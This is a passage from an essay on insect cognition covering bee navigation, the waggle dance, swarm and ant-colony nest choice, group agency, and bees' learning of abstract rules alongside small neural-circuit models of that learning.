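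A sceptic could reasonably reply that the bumblebees might just have acquired a habit of running at a certain angle to the light when they left the feeder, since they had gone home many times and always at that angle. The more a bee had foraged, the longer she kept to the old direction, as one would expect of a habit. Shortcuts are therefore important, because a new route cannot be a habit, though they don't prove that the insect has a map.

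The case for beliefs about places depends mainly on whether insects use stored vectors, and much less on whether those vectors form a map. If familiar views explained all of their navigation, the case would be much weaker. An ant that walks wherever the scene looks most familiar needs no state that represents where her nest is. Her memory works only while she is looking at the scenery, so it does poorly on detachment. An artificial skyline can mislead her, but it is hard to say what false belief she then has. *Animal navigation without mental representation* points out that people can walk a familiar route while thinking about dinner, and need not know that they are on that route.

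A map would still let a bee have more beliefs, since she could relate places to one another and not just to the hive. It would not give her desires, since a map is equally useful for getting to any place on it. Something else must have led some of Menzel's bees to fly straight home and others to go by way of the feeder. Experimenters could test whether hunger alone changes where bees fly by releasing hungry and well-fed bees at the same site.

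## The waggle dance and the decisions of swarms

Bees also learn about places from one another. A forager that has found good flowers dances on the vertical comb inside the dark hive, and bees that follow her dance can fly to flowers they have never visited. The followers have not sensed the food at its site or formed a habit of flying there.

### How the code works

The dancer runs forward in a straight line while waggling her abdomen, circles back to where she started, and runs again. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run indicates food farther away. Karl von Frisch worked out this code in the 1940s and later shared a Nobel Prize.

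Suppose the food is 60 degrees east of north from the hive and the sun is at 120 degrees, roughly south-east. The food is 60 degrees to the left of the sun, so the dancer runs at 60 degrees to the left of straight up. An hour later the sun may have moved to 140 degrees, and a bee dancing for the same food must run at 80 degrees to the left. Because the angle changes as the sun moves, a follower needs to convert it into a compass bearing, using what she has learned about the sun's position at each time of day.

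*Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* (Menzel and Galizia, 2024) found that bees that had flown to a feeder 321 metres away made about five waggles in each run of the dance, or one for every 63 metres. At that rate, bees would signal a distance of 384 metres with six waggles, which last about half a second. The scale varies with the colony and the conditions.

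Dances are imprecise. Hadjitofi and colleagues found that nearly every dancer made at least one or two runs that were more than 60 degrees off. In their detour experiment, new recruits were about as scattered as experienced foragers, and some flew more than 90 degrees away from the food. The researchers filmed the antennae of six recruits during the dance and fed the antennae's positions into a model of how a bee's brain might decode a dance. The model predicted the recruits' flights better than the dancers' angles did. Six bees is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a recruit's error partly reflects what she felt in the dark and not just what the dancer did.

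### Evidence that recruits use the code

In the 1960s the biologist Adrian Wenner argued that recruits ignored the dance and found food by its smell. In 1975 James Gould responded with an experiment that made followers misread dances. He painted over the dancers' ocelli, three small eyes that help bees detect dim light, and put a lamp in the hive. The followers could see the lamp and treated it as the sun, while the dancers kept dancing relative to gravity. Recruits mostly went where they had misread the dances as directing them, not where the dancers had been feeding.

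Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, tracked recruits by radar. The bees flew straight in roughly the direction the dance indicated, then began to search. Bees that the researchers moved to another site before release flew much the same course from there. This took them to a place with no feeder, so they could not have been tracking its smell.

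In another experiment, reported in Scientific American, foragers that fed in a short patterned tunnel danced as though they had flown a long way, and their recruits searched far beyond the tunnel. A recruit can thus act on a falsehood she got from another bee. This is good evidence on the error test if the dance gave her information about a place.

### Metres or moving scenery

The tunnel experiment raises the possibility that the length of a run represents only how much scenery flowed past the bee. Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Honeybee Odometry*, trained bees along a 580-metre route that crossed 240 metres of water. Over the first stretch of land, each metre lengthened the dancers' runs by about two milliseconds. Over water, which gave the eye less contrast to track, each metre added only about half a millisecond, so the whole crossing lengthened the runs about as much as 67 metres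 of land.

Recruits can still find the food if they fly the same route, because their own measure of distance also increases more slowly over water. On this view, a bee flies in a certain direction until enough scenery has gone by, and she needs no idea of how far away the food is.

Menzel and Galizia's results complicate this account. They had bees fly through a six-metre tunnel with patterned walls, and varied whether the bees knew the area and whether they could see landmarks through the mesh roof.

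| Bees' knowledge of the area | Route to the feeder | Waggles per run | Distance indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tunnel attached to the hive | 4.1 | 262 m |
| Good | Tunnel attached to the hive | None | Very near |
| Good | 321 m in the open | 5.1 | 321 m (sets the scale) |
| Good | 321 m, then the tunnel with landmarks visible | 4.2 | 265 m |
| Good | 321 m, then the tunnel with screens hiding landmarks | 7.6 | 481 m |

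Bees that did not know the area treated the tunnel as a long flight. For bees that knew the area, the tunnel added nothing to the danced distance unless screens hid the landmarks. The bees in the second row performed only round dances, which have no waggle run and indicate food close by. So when bees have landmarks, the danced distance depends on where the feeder is, not just on how much scenery they have passed. Colonies and conditions differed between rows, and the 265 metres in the fourth row is well short of the true distance, so the numbers are rough. Tautz and colleagues' bees had time to learn their surroundings and still signalled too short a distance after flying over water, perhaps because open water offers few landmarks.

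### The lake experiment

In the 1980s Gould reported that recruits check a dance against what they know about the landscape. Foragers collecting sugar from a boat in the middle of a lake danced for it, but hardly any recruits came. Recruits came when the boat reached the far shore. If a bee rejected the dance because there is never food in the middle of a lake, she would be combining a reported location with her own knowledge of what is there.

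Tautz and colleagues saw something similar with a feeder on a boat. Foragers danced vigorously for it, but very few recruits appeared until the boat neared an island, where recruits were already searching the shore. The researchers mention Gould's explanation as one possibility. Recruits might also have misjudged how far they had gone because they flew over the water at a different height from the dancers. Experienced foragers sometimes help recruits find a feeder by buzzing around it, but nobody saw them do this over the water.

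Margaret Wray, Seeley and others repeated the lake experiment in 2008 with more careful controls and concluded that bees do not reject dances for implausible places. Because the results conflict, the lake experiment gives little support to the claim that recruits reason about a dance before acting on it.

### Recruits released in the wrong place

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, tested whether recruits know where the food is. They trained dancers to an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive, 60 degrees east of north. They caught recruits leaving the hive, carried them in a dark box to one of five other sites in the area they knew, and tracked them by radar. If a recruit had only a flying instruction, she should fly 384 metres from the release site on the danced bearing and search around the end point. If she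 had worked out where the food was, she should at some stage head for the real feeder.

The bees started out on roughly the danced course, as Riley's had. But they flew more slowly and less directly than recruits released at the hive, and those released east of the feeder, whose course led away from it, cut the flight short. The bees then searched, and in the five groups 17, 28, 45, 69 and 94 per cent came closer to the real feeder than to the point they would have reached by flying the danced direction and distance. More than half the bees in each group made at least one marked run towards the real feeder, compared with 82 per cent of recruits released at the hive.

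The bees may have known less than these figures suggest. The three highest come from release sites east of the feeder, and the hive lay west of it. A bee that drifted towards the hive as she searched would have come closer to the feeder without knowing it was there. Wang and colleagues compared runs towards the feeder with runs towards the end point and the release site, but not with runs towards the hive. They also released recruits from a distant hive, which had never seen the area. None of these recruits made a marked run towards the feeder from one site, but 38 per cent did from another. However, drifting would not easily explain why the local recruits approached the feeder from every direction, or why some flew to the end point first and then turned back to the feeder.

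Wang and colleagues think their results require a map, because the home vectors that a bee attaches to landmarks lead only to the hive. But the recruit also has the danced vector, and she could add the two. Suppose she recognises a tree whose home vector is 500 metres due west. The dance has put the food 333 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive. The food is therefore 167 metres west and 192 metres north of the tree, or about 254 metres to the north-west. A bee could do this sum without a map, but she would have to treat the danced vector as information about where the food is relative to the hive, not as a movement to carry out.

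Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, asked whether recruits also expect particular scenery. Their dancers flew north along a gravel road. The researchers released recruits at the hive, on another gravel road running the same way, or on grassland 185 metres from that second road. All 21 recruits released at the hive began with a straight flight, as did 19 of 24 on the other road and 12 of 21 on the grass. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. Their searches differed more. Bees released on the road searched along it, while most of those on the grass stayed near where they had started. The dance contains no information about roads, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a recruit remembers from her own earlier flights what lies along the route the dance indicates.

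A simpler explanation is that bees like to follow roads. Recruits from a distant area did not follow this one, but they are a poor comparison because they made no straight flights and stayed close to where they were released. Another group had followed the dances of bees that flew over grassland. At one release site they ignored the road, but at the other, the spot on the road used in the main experiment, they searched partly along it. They may have done so because their own feeder also lay beside that road. Recruits plausibly expect certain scenery, but the controls do not yet establish this.

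### Statement or command

The code does not settle whether a dance works like a statement that there is food in a certain place or like a command to go there. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that it works like both at once. She called such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A host who calls "dinner's ready" likewise both informs her guests and summons them.

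Millikan derives the content of a signal from the conditions its users need to succeed. Over many generations, followers have found food because it was where the dance indicated, and this success explains why bees still dance. So the dance represents food at a place, even if bees measure the distance by how much scenery moves past them. Its function is also to get followers to go there, so it directs them too.

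She thinks such signals are more primitive than beliefs and desires because their information is already tied to an action. If a recruit has only an internal copy of the dance, including its built-in instruction, the bee has neither a belief nor a desire about the food.

Some of what followers do suggests that they separate the information in a dance from the instruction. Hasenjager and colleagues note that the vast majority of bees following dances already know at least one of the food sources indicated. Von Frisch noticed that experienced foragers take little interest in dances that do not match their own experience, and Seeley's waiting foragers start work again when they meet a dance for their old site. These bees use the information in a dance without necessarily following it as an instruction. If the recruits that Wang and colleagues displaced in 2023 did head for the feeder, they also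 used the information to make a different flight from the one the dance prescribed.

One could still describe all this as a command with conditions, such as "fly there, unless you already have somewhere better to go". But each added condition makes the follower's response depend more on her own state and less on the instruction. At some point it becomes simpler to say that the dance gives her information and her own state determines how she responds to it.

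The dancer's side of the exchange is less like human speech. In *Honey bees increase recruitment effort when dance information is honest* (2026), Oxman, Feinerman and Shafir tested whether dancers notice if their dances help other bees find food. A dancer could always feed at the feeder, but her followers found it full, found it empty, or were caught on arrival. The researchers then moved the feeder to a new place. Dancers whose followers had found food performed more circuits for the new site over time, and dancers whose followers had been caught performed fewer. Those whose followers had found the feeder empty did not change. A speaker who cared about the truth would surely respond to being wrong, so the dancers seem to be encouraged by successful recruits more than they are concerned with accuracy.

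The same holds for a study by Tao Lin and colleagues, also from 2026, which found that dancers become less precise when they have few followers. UC San Diego's *Bee dancing is better with the right audience* (2026) presents the dance as a socially responsive form of communication. But according to a summary quoted in Language Log's *Audience design in bee dancing* (2026), precision probably falls because dancers move around more looking for an audience. They may detect followers by touch, and they need no idea of what their followers know.

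### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring a crowded colony divides. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they cluster on a branch while scouts look for a hollow tree. Beekman (2007) describes several hundred scouts flying out and a dozen or so finding suitable cavities. These scouts dance on the surface of the cluster, using the same code that foragers use for food. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites, and may dance in turn.

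A scout's first dance is longer for a better site. According to *Moving without a purpose*, she goes back to check the site after each bout of dancing, and dances less each time she returns until she stops. Suppose one scout makes 100 circuits in her first dance for an excellent site, another makes 30 for a mediocre one, and each makes 15 fewer in every later dance. The first scout makes 385 circuits in all and the second makes 45, so a ratio of about three to one in the first dance becomes nearly nine to one in total.

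In *Consensus Building during Nest-Site Selection in Honey Bee Swarms* (2003), Seeley examined why scouts for losing sites stop dancing. He found that a scout's urge to dance fades by itself, even when her site is good, and not because she has compared it with a better one and changed her mind. Scouts for poor sites stop sooner because they begin with less enthusiasm. The swarm can therefore settle on the best site even though few scouts have compared it with any other.

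A swarm often settles on the best available nest site. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman took swarms to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few natural cavities. They offered each swarm five nest boxes, only one of which was large enough to be really attractive, and the swarms chose it in four of five trials.

Scouts also interfere with one another's dancing. Seeley and colleagues reported in 2012 that a scout from one site will butt her head against a dancer for another and give a short beep, and that a dancer that receives enough of these stop signals stops dancing. The swarm prepares to leave when enough scouts are at one site at the same time, which biologists call a quorum. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by placing five good boxes side by side, which spread the scouts over five entrances. The dancers came to agree as usual, but the swarms took much longer to get ready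 to fly. The scouts must therefore respond to the number of bees at a nest entrance, not to agreement among the dancers.

### Scouts and neurons

When a monkey has to judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, one group of cells in its brain becomes more active as evidence for left builds up, and another as evidence for right builds up. In a standard model, the two groups inhibit each other, their activity leaks away over time, and the monkey answers when one group's activity reaches a threshold. James Marshall and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that models of house-hunting insects have a very similar form. The number of scouts for a site corresponds to a group's activity, fading dances to the leak, stop signals to the inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

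The comparison helps to explain what stop signals do. Darren Pais and colleagues analysed a simple case with two equally good sites in 2013. Let a and b be the fractions of scouts committed to each site, u the fraction still uncommitted, v the quality of the sites and σ the strength of the stop signals. Support for the first site changes at the rate

da/dt = vu + vau − a/v − σab

The four terms count the scouts that find the site for themselves, those that dancers recruit, those that lose interest, and those that the other side's stop signals silence. The equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives the growth of any lead:

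d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)(vu − 1/v)

Stop signals don't directly change the lead of one side over the other, because they remove scouts from both equally. A small lead grows only when u, the uncommitted share of scouts, is greater than 1/v². Stop signals raise u by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, and the side with more dancers then recruits more of them. In the balanced state, u rises above 1/v² once σ exceeds 4v³/(v² − 1)².

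This threshold is about 3.6 for sites of quality 2 and about 0.9 for sites of quality 5. If σ is 2, a swarm would stay undecided between two poor sites, giving its scouts time to find a better one, but would quickly pick one of two good sites. No bee has to know that the sites are equal or that waiting would be wise. The model applies to real swarms only to the extent that their scouts find sites, recruit and lose interest at the modelled rates.

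### When colonies choose better than ants

Colonies of the tiny ant *Temnothorax* live in rock cracks or hollow acorns and choose new nests much as honeybee swarms do, except that a scout leads one nestmate at a time to her site. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt used these ants to compare a colony's choices with those of its members.

The ants prefer dark cavities with small entrances. Suppose one nest is darker and another has the smaller entrance. An experimenter then adds a third nest that is as dark as the first but has an even larger entrance. Because the third nest is worse than the first, it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. People are often swayed by a useless third option of this kind. In experiments that Sasaki and Pratt published in 2011, single ants were swayed too, but whole colonies were not.

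This is probably because an ant choosing alone visits all the nests, and comparing them distorts her judgement. In a colony, most ants visit only one nest and decide how eagerly to recruit for it. Sasaki and Pratt supported this explanation in 2012 by offering single ants and colonies either two nests or eight. Single ants did worse with eight, apparently because they had too much to compare, but colonies did equally well with either number.

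In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues varied how much two nests differed in brightness. Ant colonies outperformed single ants when the difference was hard to detect, but not when it was obvious. Recruited ants recruit others, so a colony can build up support for the worse nest before enough ants have found the better one.

### Whether the colony believes or prefers anything

Biologists often describe colonies as decision-makers. In Steigman's *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability* (2026), Sharoni Shafir, one of Oxman's co-authors, calls the honeybee colony a superorganism with collective wisdom. Such language may just be shorthand for what the bees do together.

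Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. They stress that a group's attitudes need not match those of its members. Suppose three committee members vote on whether a bridge is cheap and whether it is safe, and will build it only if it is both. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only cheap, and one thinks it is only safe. If the committee votes on the two reasons separately, each gets a majority, and the committee will decide to build a bridge that most of its members reject.

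A swarm can also choose a site that few of its members prefer, because a scout that has seen only one cavity cannot prefer it to another. If anything prefers the 40-litre hole to the 15-litre hole, it seems to be the swarm. In a 2009 computer model of house-hunting by List, Christian Elsholtz and Seeley, swarms chose well when scouts used one another's dances to decide where to look but judged each site for themselves.

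Bryce Huebner, in *Macrocognition* (2014), is also willing to credit some groups with minds. He looks for a group whose parts process different information and pass it on, so that the group does something no part does alone. He rules out cases where the members' own minds already explain the group's behaviour.

Robert Rupert has argued that they usually do. If we know what each scout represents, whom she recruits and when she gives up, we can predict which hole the swarm will choose, and attributing a further belief to the swarm explains nothing more. This reasoning does not also rule out beliefs in an individual insect, even though we could in principle predict her behaviour from her neurons. A neuron does not represent a hole in a tree, whereas each scout apparently does. We need to describe a bee as a whole to explain how she uses information about places, but we already have such descriptions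 of the scouts before we say anything about the swarm.

Rupert's objection is strongest against beliefs about particular places. It is weaker against preferences, because Sasaki and Pratt found consistency in the colony but not in its individual ants. Even so, we can explain that consistency through the ants' interactions, without attributing a mental state to the colony.

Of the five tests, the swarm easily passes detachment, because it sets off for a tree it can't sense from the branch, though only the scouts know the way. It also does fairly well on separate wants, judging by house-hunting ants. Nigel Franks and colleagues found in 2003 that *Temnothorax* colonies in harsh conditions accept a smaller quorum, so they choose faster but make more mistakes. The colony's need changes its decision without any new information about the nests.

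Shared use is harder to find in a swarm, because the distribution of scouts over sites serves only to choose a home and breaks up once the swarm moves in. The case for it is stronger in a settled hive. When the hive overheats, workers unload water collectors more eagerly, the collectors dance more, and other bees fly to water. The need for water arises in one group of bees, the information about where to find it is held by another, and the two combine to send foragers out. But an individual bee that follows a dance for water can also use it only if she is ready to forage, so the hive's separation of needs from information may just repeat a separation already present in its members.

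Recombination is the swarm's weakest point. The swarm can attach any level of support to any site that scouts discover, but it can do little else. If scouts dance less for a damp cavity and less for a small one, the swarm has the same low count in both cases and cannot represent that one of them is damp. A single scout may therefore know more about a cavity than the swarm does.

The number of scouts at a site also reflects how good the cavity is and starts the flight when it reaches the quorum. A belief-desire architecture would keep these two functions apart, so the number is a better example of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representation than of a belief or a desire.

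On the error test, a swarm can choose badly, as one of the five on Appledore Island did. It is less clear that the swarm was wrong about something, since its scouts may have recruited too few bees to the good box. An experimenter could make the case clearer by swapping a good box for a poor one as soon as the quorum had formed. If the swarm still flew there, its scouts would be acting on an outdated assessment, and Rupert would attribute the mistake to them. Swarms can also fail in a way that has no counterpart in a person with a false belief. Martin Lindauer, who studied house-hunting in the 1950s, saw a swarm take off while its scouts were still divided between two sites, and the bees tried to go both ways at once.

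## Abstract rules learned by bees and the small circuits that copy them

A scout bee inspecting a hollow tree needs to register how big and dry it is. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether a single bee can also learn how two things are related, whatever the two things are.

### The delayed matching test

In a study published in 2001, Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. A bee passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then reached a chamber from which she could see both arms, one marked with blue and the other with yellow. The sugar was in the arm that matched the sample, never at the sample itself. As Giurfa (2021) explains in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, the sample changed between visits and the reward switched arms at random, so preferring one colour or one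 side would not have helped her.

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bees needed 60 trials to learn the rule, compared with about three to learn that one colour or smell goes with sugar. By the end they chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50.

With only two colours, a bee could match the sample without any idea of sameness by learning four separate cases: after blue, enter blue and avoid yellow; after yellow, enter yellow and avoid blue. So the researchers swapped the colours for black-and-white stripes, either vertical or horizontal, and gave no sugar during the test. The bees mostly chose the stripes that matched the new sample. Bees trained on stripes or smells also went on to match colours. Lee (2001), in *same difference*, reports that by luck the bees would have matched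 colours this well less than once in 10,000 times, and transferred the rule to stripes this well less than once in 2,000. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whichever arm differed from the sample, and transferred that too.

The bee can no longer see the sample when she chooses, so she must remember it briefly. Zhang, Bock and colleagues (2005), in *Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees*, found that bees did worse as the delay after the sample grew, and the memory lasts about five seconds.

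Some sceptics have suggested that matching is only a form of flower constancy, foragers' habit of sticking to one kind of flower while it provides food. Giurfa answers that flower constancy depends on getting food from the flower, whereas the sample gave none, and that constancy could not lead a bee to choose the arm that differs from the sample. This seems right, though it doesn't rule out other simple explanations.

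### Above, below, zero and one more

Researchers have since taught bees a wide range of rules, many of which Giurfa (2025) reviews in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*. In one experiment, some bees found sugar at displays with a shape above a horizontal bar and bitter quinine at displays with the shape below it. Other bees learned the reverse. When the experimenters introduced a shape the bees had never seen, the bees still chose the display with the shape in the rewarded position.

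Another experiment combined two rules. Rewarded displays had to show two pictures that were in the correct spatial arrangement and differed from each other. The bees applied both rules to new pictures. When the experimenters offered one display that obeyed only the spatial rule and another that obeyed only the difference rule, the bees showed no preference, which suggests that they gave the rules equal weight.

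The work on number began with a matching test in which bees saw two or three items at the entrance and had to choose the display with the same number. They transferred this to items of new colours and shapes, but often failed with four or more. In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained bees to choose the smaller of two numbers between one and four, then offered them a single item and a blank sheet. The bees chose the blank sheet, as though zero were less than one, and they chose it more often when the alternative had six items than when it had one.

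Howard's group also taught bees something like arithmetic. If the sample was blue, the sugar was at the display with one more item than the sample, and if it was yellow, at the display with one fewer. The bees applied the rule to a new number. To show that bees add or subtract exactly one, experimenters must sometimes give both displays more items than the sample, or both fewer, because otherwise the bees could succeed by choosing more for blue and fewer for yellow.

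### What the bees look at

Bees apparently don't take in the whole arrangement of a shape above a bar at a glance, as people do. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) used high-speed cameras to film honeybees doing the above-and-below task. In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, they propose that bees need to inspect only the bottom of each display. If the bar is there, the shape must be above it, and if anything else is there, the shape must be below.

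This strategy also works with new shapes, because the bar stays the same. A bee that had learned only "land where the bar is at the bottom" would pass the transfer test without relating the shape to the bar. The strategy would work less well in the two-rule experiment, where both pictures were new. But a bee could perhaps have learned the spatial rule there from the overall outline of the pair, since two pictures side by side are wider than they are tall.

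Close inspection seems to be normal for bees. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025) filmed bumblebees that had learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. The bees flew up to the patterns and inspected them in turn before landing or leaving. *Approach Direction Prior to Landing Explains Patterns of Colour Learning in Bees* (2021) reports that what a bee learns about colours depends on how she flies towards them. It recommends ruling out such effects before accepting that bees recognise human faces or prefer Monet to Picasso.

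Bees can also change strategy during training. In an experiment on relative size, bumblebees switched partway through to a simpler method, repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing after a failure. The order of their choices showed this switch, although the bees had seemed to have learned to choose by comparing shapes.

### Number or the amount of edge

Four dots have more total edge than two dots with the same total black area. They also usually spread over a wider space, and a bee flying across them passes more changes from dark to light. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, measured these properties in the displays from the zero experiment. The area was constant, but the amount of edge and the fineness of the pattern rose almost exactly in step with number.

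They then trained 20 honeybees on the same displays, ten to choose more items and ten to choose fewer. After a bee had made at least eight correct choices out of ten, they gave her three tests without sugar.

| Test | Number of items | Edge, spread and fineness | What the bees chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shape | Differed | Differed in the same direction | 71.3% followed the trained rule |
| Equal numbers | Two against two | Differed | 67.5% followed edge, spread and fineness |
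| Conflict | Three against two | Greater in the display with two | 63.3% followed edge, spread and fineness, against number |

Researchers usually take results like the first as evidence that an animal is using number, but the other two show that these bees were using something else. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine simulated neurons that responded only to the fineness of the pattern, and it reproduced the bees' results in the zero experiment. A blank sheet has no pattern, so it falls at the bottom of the fineness scale, and the network can place it there without a concept of zero.

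In 2025 Giurfa still interpreted the zero experiment as numerical and described its displays as controlled to exclude simple cues, but the measurements show that those controls were incomplete. Experiments in which following a rule of "more" or "less" leads to the wrong choice provide a better reply. Maria Bortot and colleagues trained some bees to choose three items over two, then offered them three or four. A bee looking for more edge should have chosen four, but the bees preferred three. Bees trained to choose three over four likewise preferred three to two. They had apparently learned a particular quantity, though it could still have been an amount of edge rather than a number of items.

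Bumblebees provide stronger evidence. MaBouDi and colleagues describe an earlier test in which bumblebees saw ten displays at once, including pairs with equal numbers of items but different amounts of edge, area, spread or fineness. The bees favoured neither display in a pair, so they were probably not using those cues. The researchers caution that the bees might have gone by how long it took to inspect each display. They do not claim that every study of animal number is wrong, and they suggest testing across the senses. Monkeys can match a mixed sequence of shapes and tones to a display with the same total number of squares, and it is hard to see what the tones and squares share apart from number.

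### A circuit that learns sameness

Cope and colleagues tested whether a network resembling the bee's mushroom bodies could learn to match. Their model has 144 input cells, 5,000 of the small neurons that fill the mushroom body, and eight output cells. Half the output cells promote approaching what the bee is looking at, and the other half promote turning away. Six other cells add up the activity of all the small neurons and inhibit the output cells.

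The model works in three steps:

1. A picture at the maze entrance activates a particular set of the small neurons.
2. If the simulated bee then sees the same picture in an arm of the maze, those neurons respond at only 0.7 of their earlier strength. Cope and colleagues based this on recordings from real bees, in which the response to a repeated smell falls by up to a half.
3. The six inhibitory cells have a high threshold, so they fire for a new picture and stay silent for a repeated one.

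The inhibitory cells therefore signal whether the picture is new, whichever picture it is. Learning changes how strongly they inhibit the "go" cells. If w is that strength, then each time the simulated bee chooses a new picture,

Δw = −0.03 × (R − 2/3)

where R is 1 if she gets sugar and 0 if she doesn't. Without sugar, w rises by 0.02, and with sugar it falls by 0.01.

Suppose the "go" and "turn away" cells receive equal excitation and the inhibition of each starts at 0.5, so the bee has no preference. In matching training, the new picture is always the wrong one. Ten wrong choices raise w, the inhibition of the "go" cells, to 0.7. A new picture then leaves her "go" cells 0.2 weaker than her "turn away" cells, and she tends to avoid it. If the experimenter instead rewards the picture that differs, ten correct choices lower w to 0.4, and she tends to approach new pictures. In both cases she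 has learned about newness rather than about blue or yellow, so the rule carries over to stripes she has never seen.

The simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real bees and transferred the rule about as well. Like real bees, they were slower to learn to choose the different picture than the matching one. An earlier model, designed for robots, learned in three trials what takes a bee 60. When Cope and colleagues kept the connections from the inhibitory cells fixed, the simulated bees no longer transferred the rule. The same network could also learn ordinary links between smells and sugar, and learn to respond to either of two smells but not to their mixture.

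The model makes the simplifying assumption that a bee recognises each picture reliably as she flies, and Cope and colleagues tuned both the drop in response and the threshold of the inhibitory cells by hand. It also does not fully explain how long bees remember the sample. The weakened response in real bees lasts for several minutes, but bees forget the sample in about five seconds. Either something else limits their memory, or they use another kind of memory trace to match the pictures.

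The circuit would also have difficulty matching by number. Two blue squares and two yellow stars look different and would activate different small neurons, so the circuit would treat the second pair as new. Cope and colleagues think their network could in theory learn quantities from how strongly each one drives the small neurons, but they did not simulate this.

The model also predicts that untrained bees slightly prefer the picture that does not match. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the 2001 results, but Giurfa says that the learning curves for some of these tasks start at chance. An experiment designed to measure bees' first choices could settle the disagreement and test the model.

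### Four units that estimate number

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, started from how bees fly when they inspect a display. Bees inspect it from one or two centimetres away, so they see only a patch about that wide. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspected the items one by one and returned to fewer than one in a hundred. Flying over a display is therefore like moving a torch beam across a wall in the dark, with each item producing a flicker.

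The network has four simulated neurons:

- One responds when brightness changes.
- One receives a strong signal from the first and remembers any recent change.
- One receives a weak signal from the first, so its activity builds up a little with each item and slowly fades.
- One subtracts the build-up from the memory of recent change, so its activity falls as the number of items rises.

To choose two items over four, the simulated bee leaves a display if the activity of the last neuron drops below about 0.8 before it finishes inspecting, and lands otherwise. To choose the larger number, it does the opposite. It judges each display separately, starting afresh each time, and never compares two displays.

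Given the recorded flight of a bee that had learned to choose two items, the network landed and left where she did. It could tell apart numbers up to about four to six. As in the zero experiment, it did better when the numbers were further apart. But it also succeeded in choosing a blank sheet over two items, which the real bees failed to do.

Howard's group had not recorded flights in the zero experiment, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal flight that passes over every item exactly once. They also set the connections by hand. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* (2020) raises the question of how a bee could learn them.

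The four-unit model depends heavily on its assumption about the flight. To visit each item once, a bee must remember which items she has visited, and the four units contain no such memory. Vasas and Chittka note that bees avoid flowers they have just emptied, so bees probably have the memory they need. The counting takes so few units partly because another part of the bee keeps the items apart. Even so, *Counting insects* (2018) points out that an earlier model that takes in all the items at once needed only 530 units, which would hardly show in the anatomy of a fruit fly's brain.

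The network's rule for choosing also seems too simple to explain some of the evidence. Vasas and Chittka predict that bees cannot pick the middle of three numbers, because a single threshold can only separate low from high. Bortot's bees were never offered three numbers at once, but those trained to choose three over two still preferred three when the alternative was four. A bee with one threshold would have chosen four. To choose three both times, a bee would need to remember a target number and pick whatever came closest to it. The arithmetic experiment requires more, since a bee has to remember the sample's number, adjust it according to a colour, and compare the result with each display.

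Other predictions of the model are easier to test. Bees should count less well if they view the display from further away. They should underestimate the number if something delays them while scanning, because the build-up fades. They should also be unable to count items that differ from the background only in colour, because the neurons that detect such changes are colour-blind.

### What a small circuit proves

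Vasas and Chittka conclude that counting does not need concepts, since their network solves the tasks with no "understanding". Cope and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from a similar result, that learning an abstract concept may not be much harder than learning a simple association. Psychologists often follow Lloyd Morgan's rule of not explaining behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Cope and colleagues reply that applying this rule requires knowing which processes are higher, and that this depends on the circuits each process needs.

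A working model shows that a small circuit is enough for a task, but the bee may use a different one. Even finding the bee's own circuit would not show that the bee has no concept, because people's concepts also depend on circuits. If someone traced the neurons that let a child recognise matching socks, we would still think she had an idea of sameness.

The above-and-below test was weak, because a bee could pass it by looking at one end of the display. The zero test was also weak, and there is direct evidence that bees trained on its displays use something other than number. The matching test is stronger. In Cope's model, the inhibitory cells respond to whether a picture is the same as the last one, regardless of what the picture shows, which is roughly what the experimenters meant to test. If bees work this way, they have learned an abstract relation with a small circuit.

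The model's newness signal may still be too limited to count as a concept. Under the generality constraint, a concept has to be able to enter different thoughts, and this signal leads only to approaching or turning away. A bee with nothing more could not use it to register that the scent at the hive entrance is the same as yesterday's. Giurfa describes a similar limitation in real bees. Bees that learned to go from a sign, such as the letter N, to a display of two items could not then go from two items to the sign, although they could apply what they had learned to items of new shapes and colours. A person who knows that N stands for two can usually go in both directions. The bees seem to have learned a one-way link from the sign to displays of two items in general.

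The two-rule experiment is the best evidence against such a narrow interpretation, because the bees used a rule about difference together with one about spatial arrangement. Neither Cope's model nor Vasas and Chittka's model reproduces that result. Giurfa says that bees use concepts because they meet the same experimental criteria as vertebrates, whatever the nature of their knowledge. That is a reasonable way to compare species, but it doesn't show whether a bee's rule plays the role of a belief.

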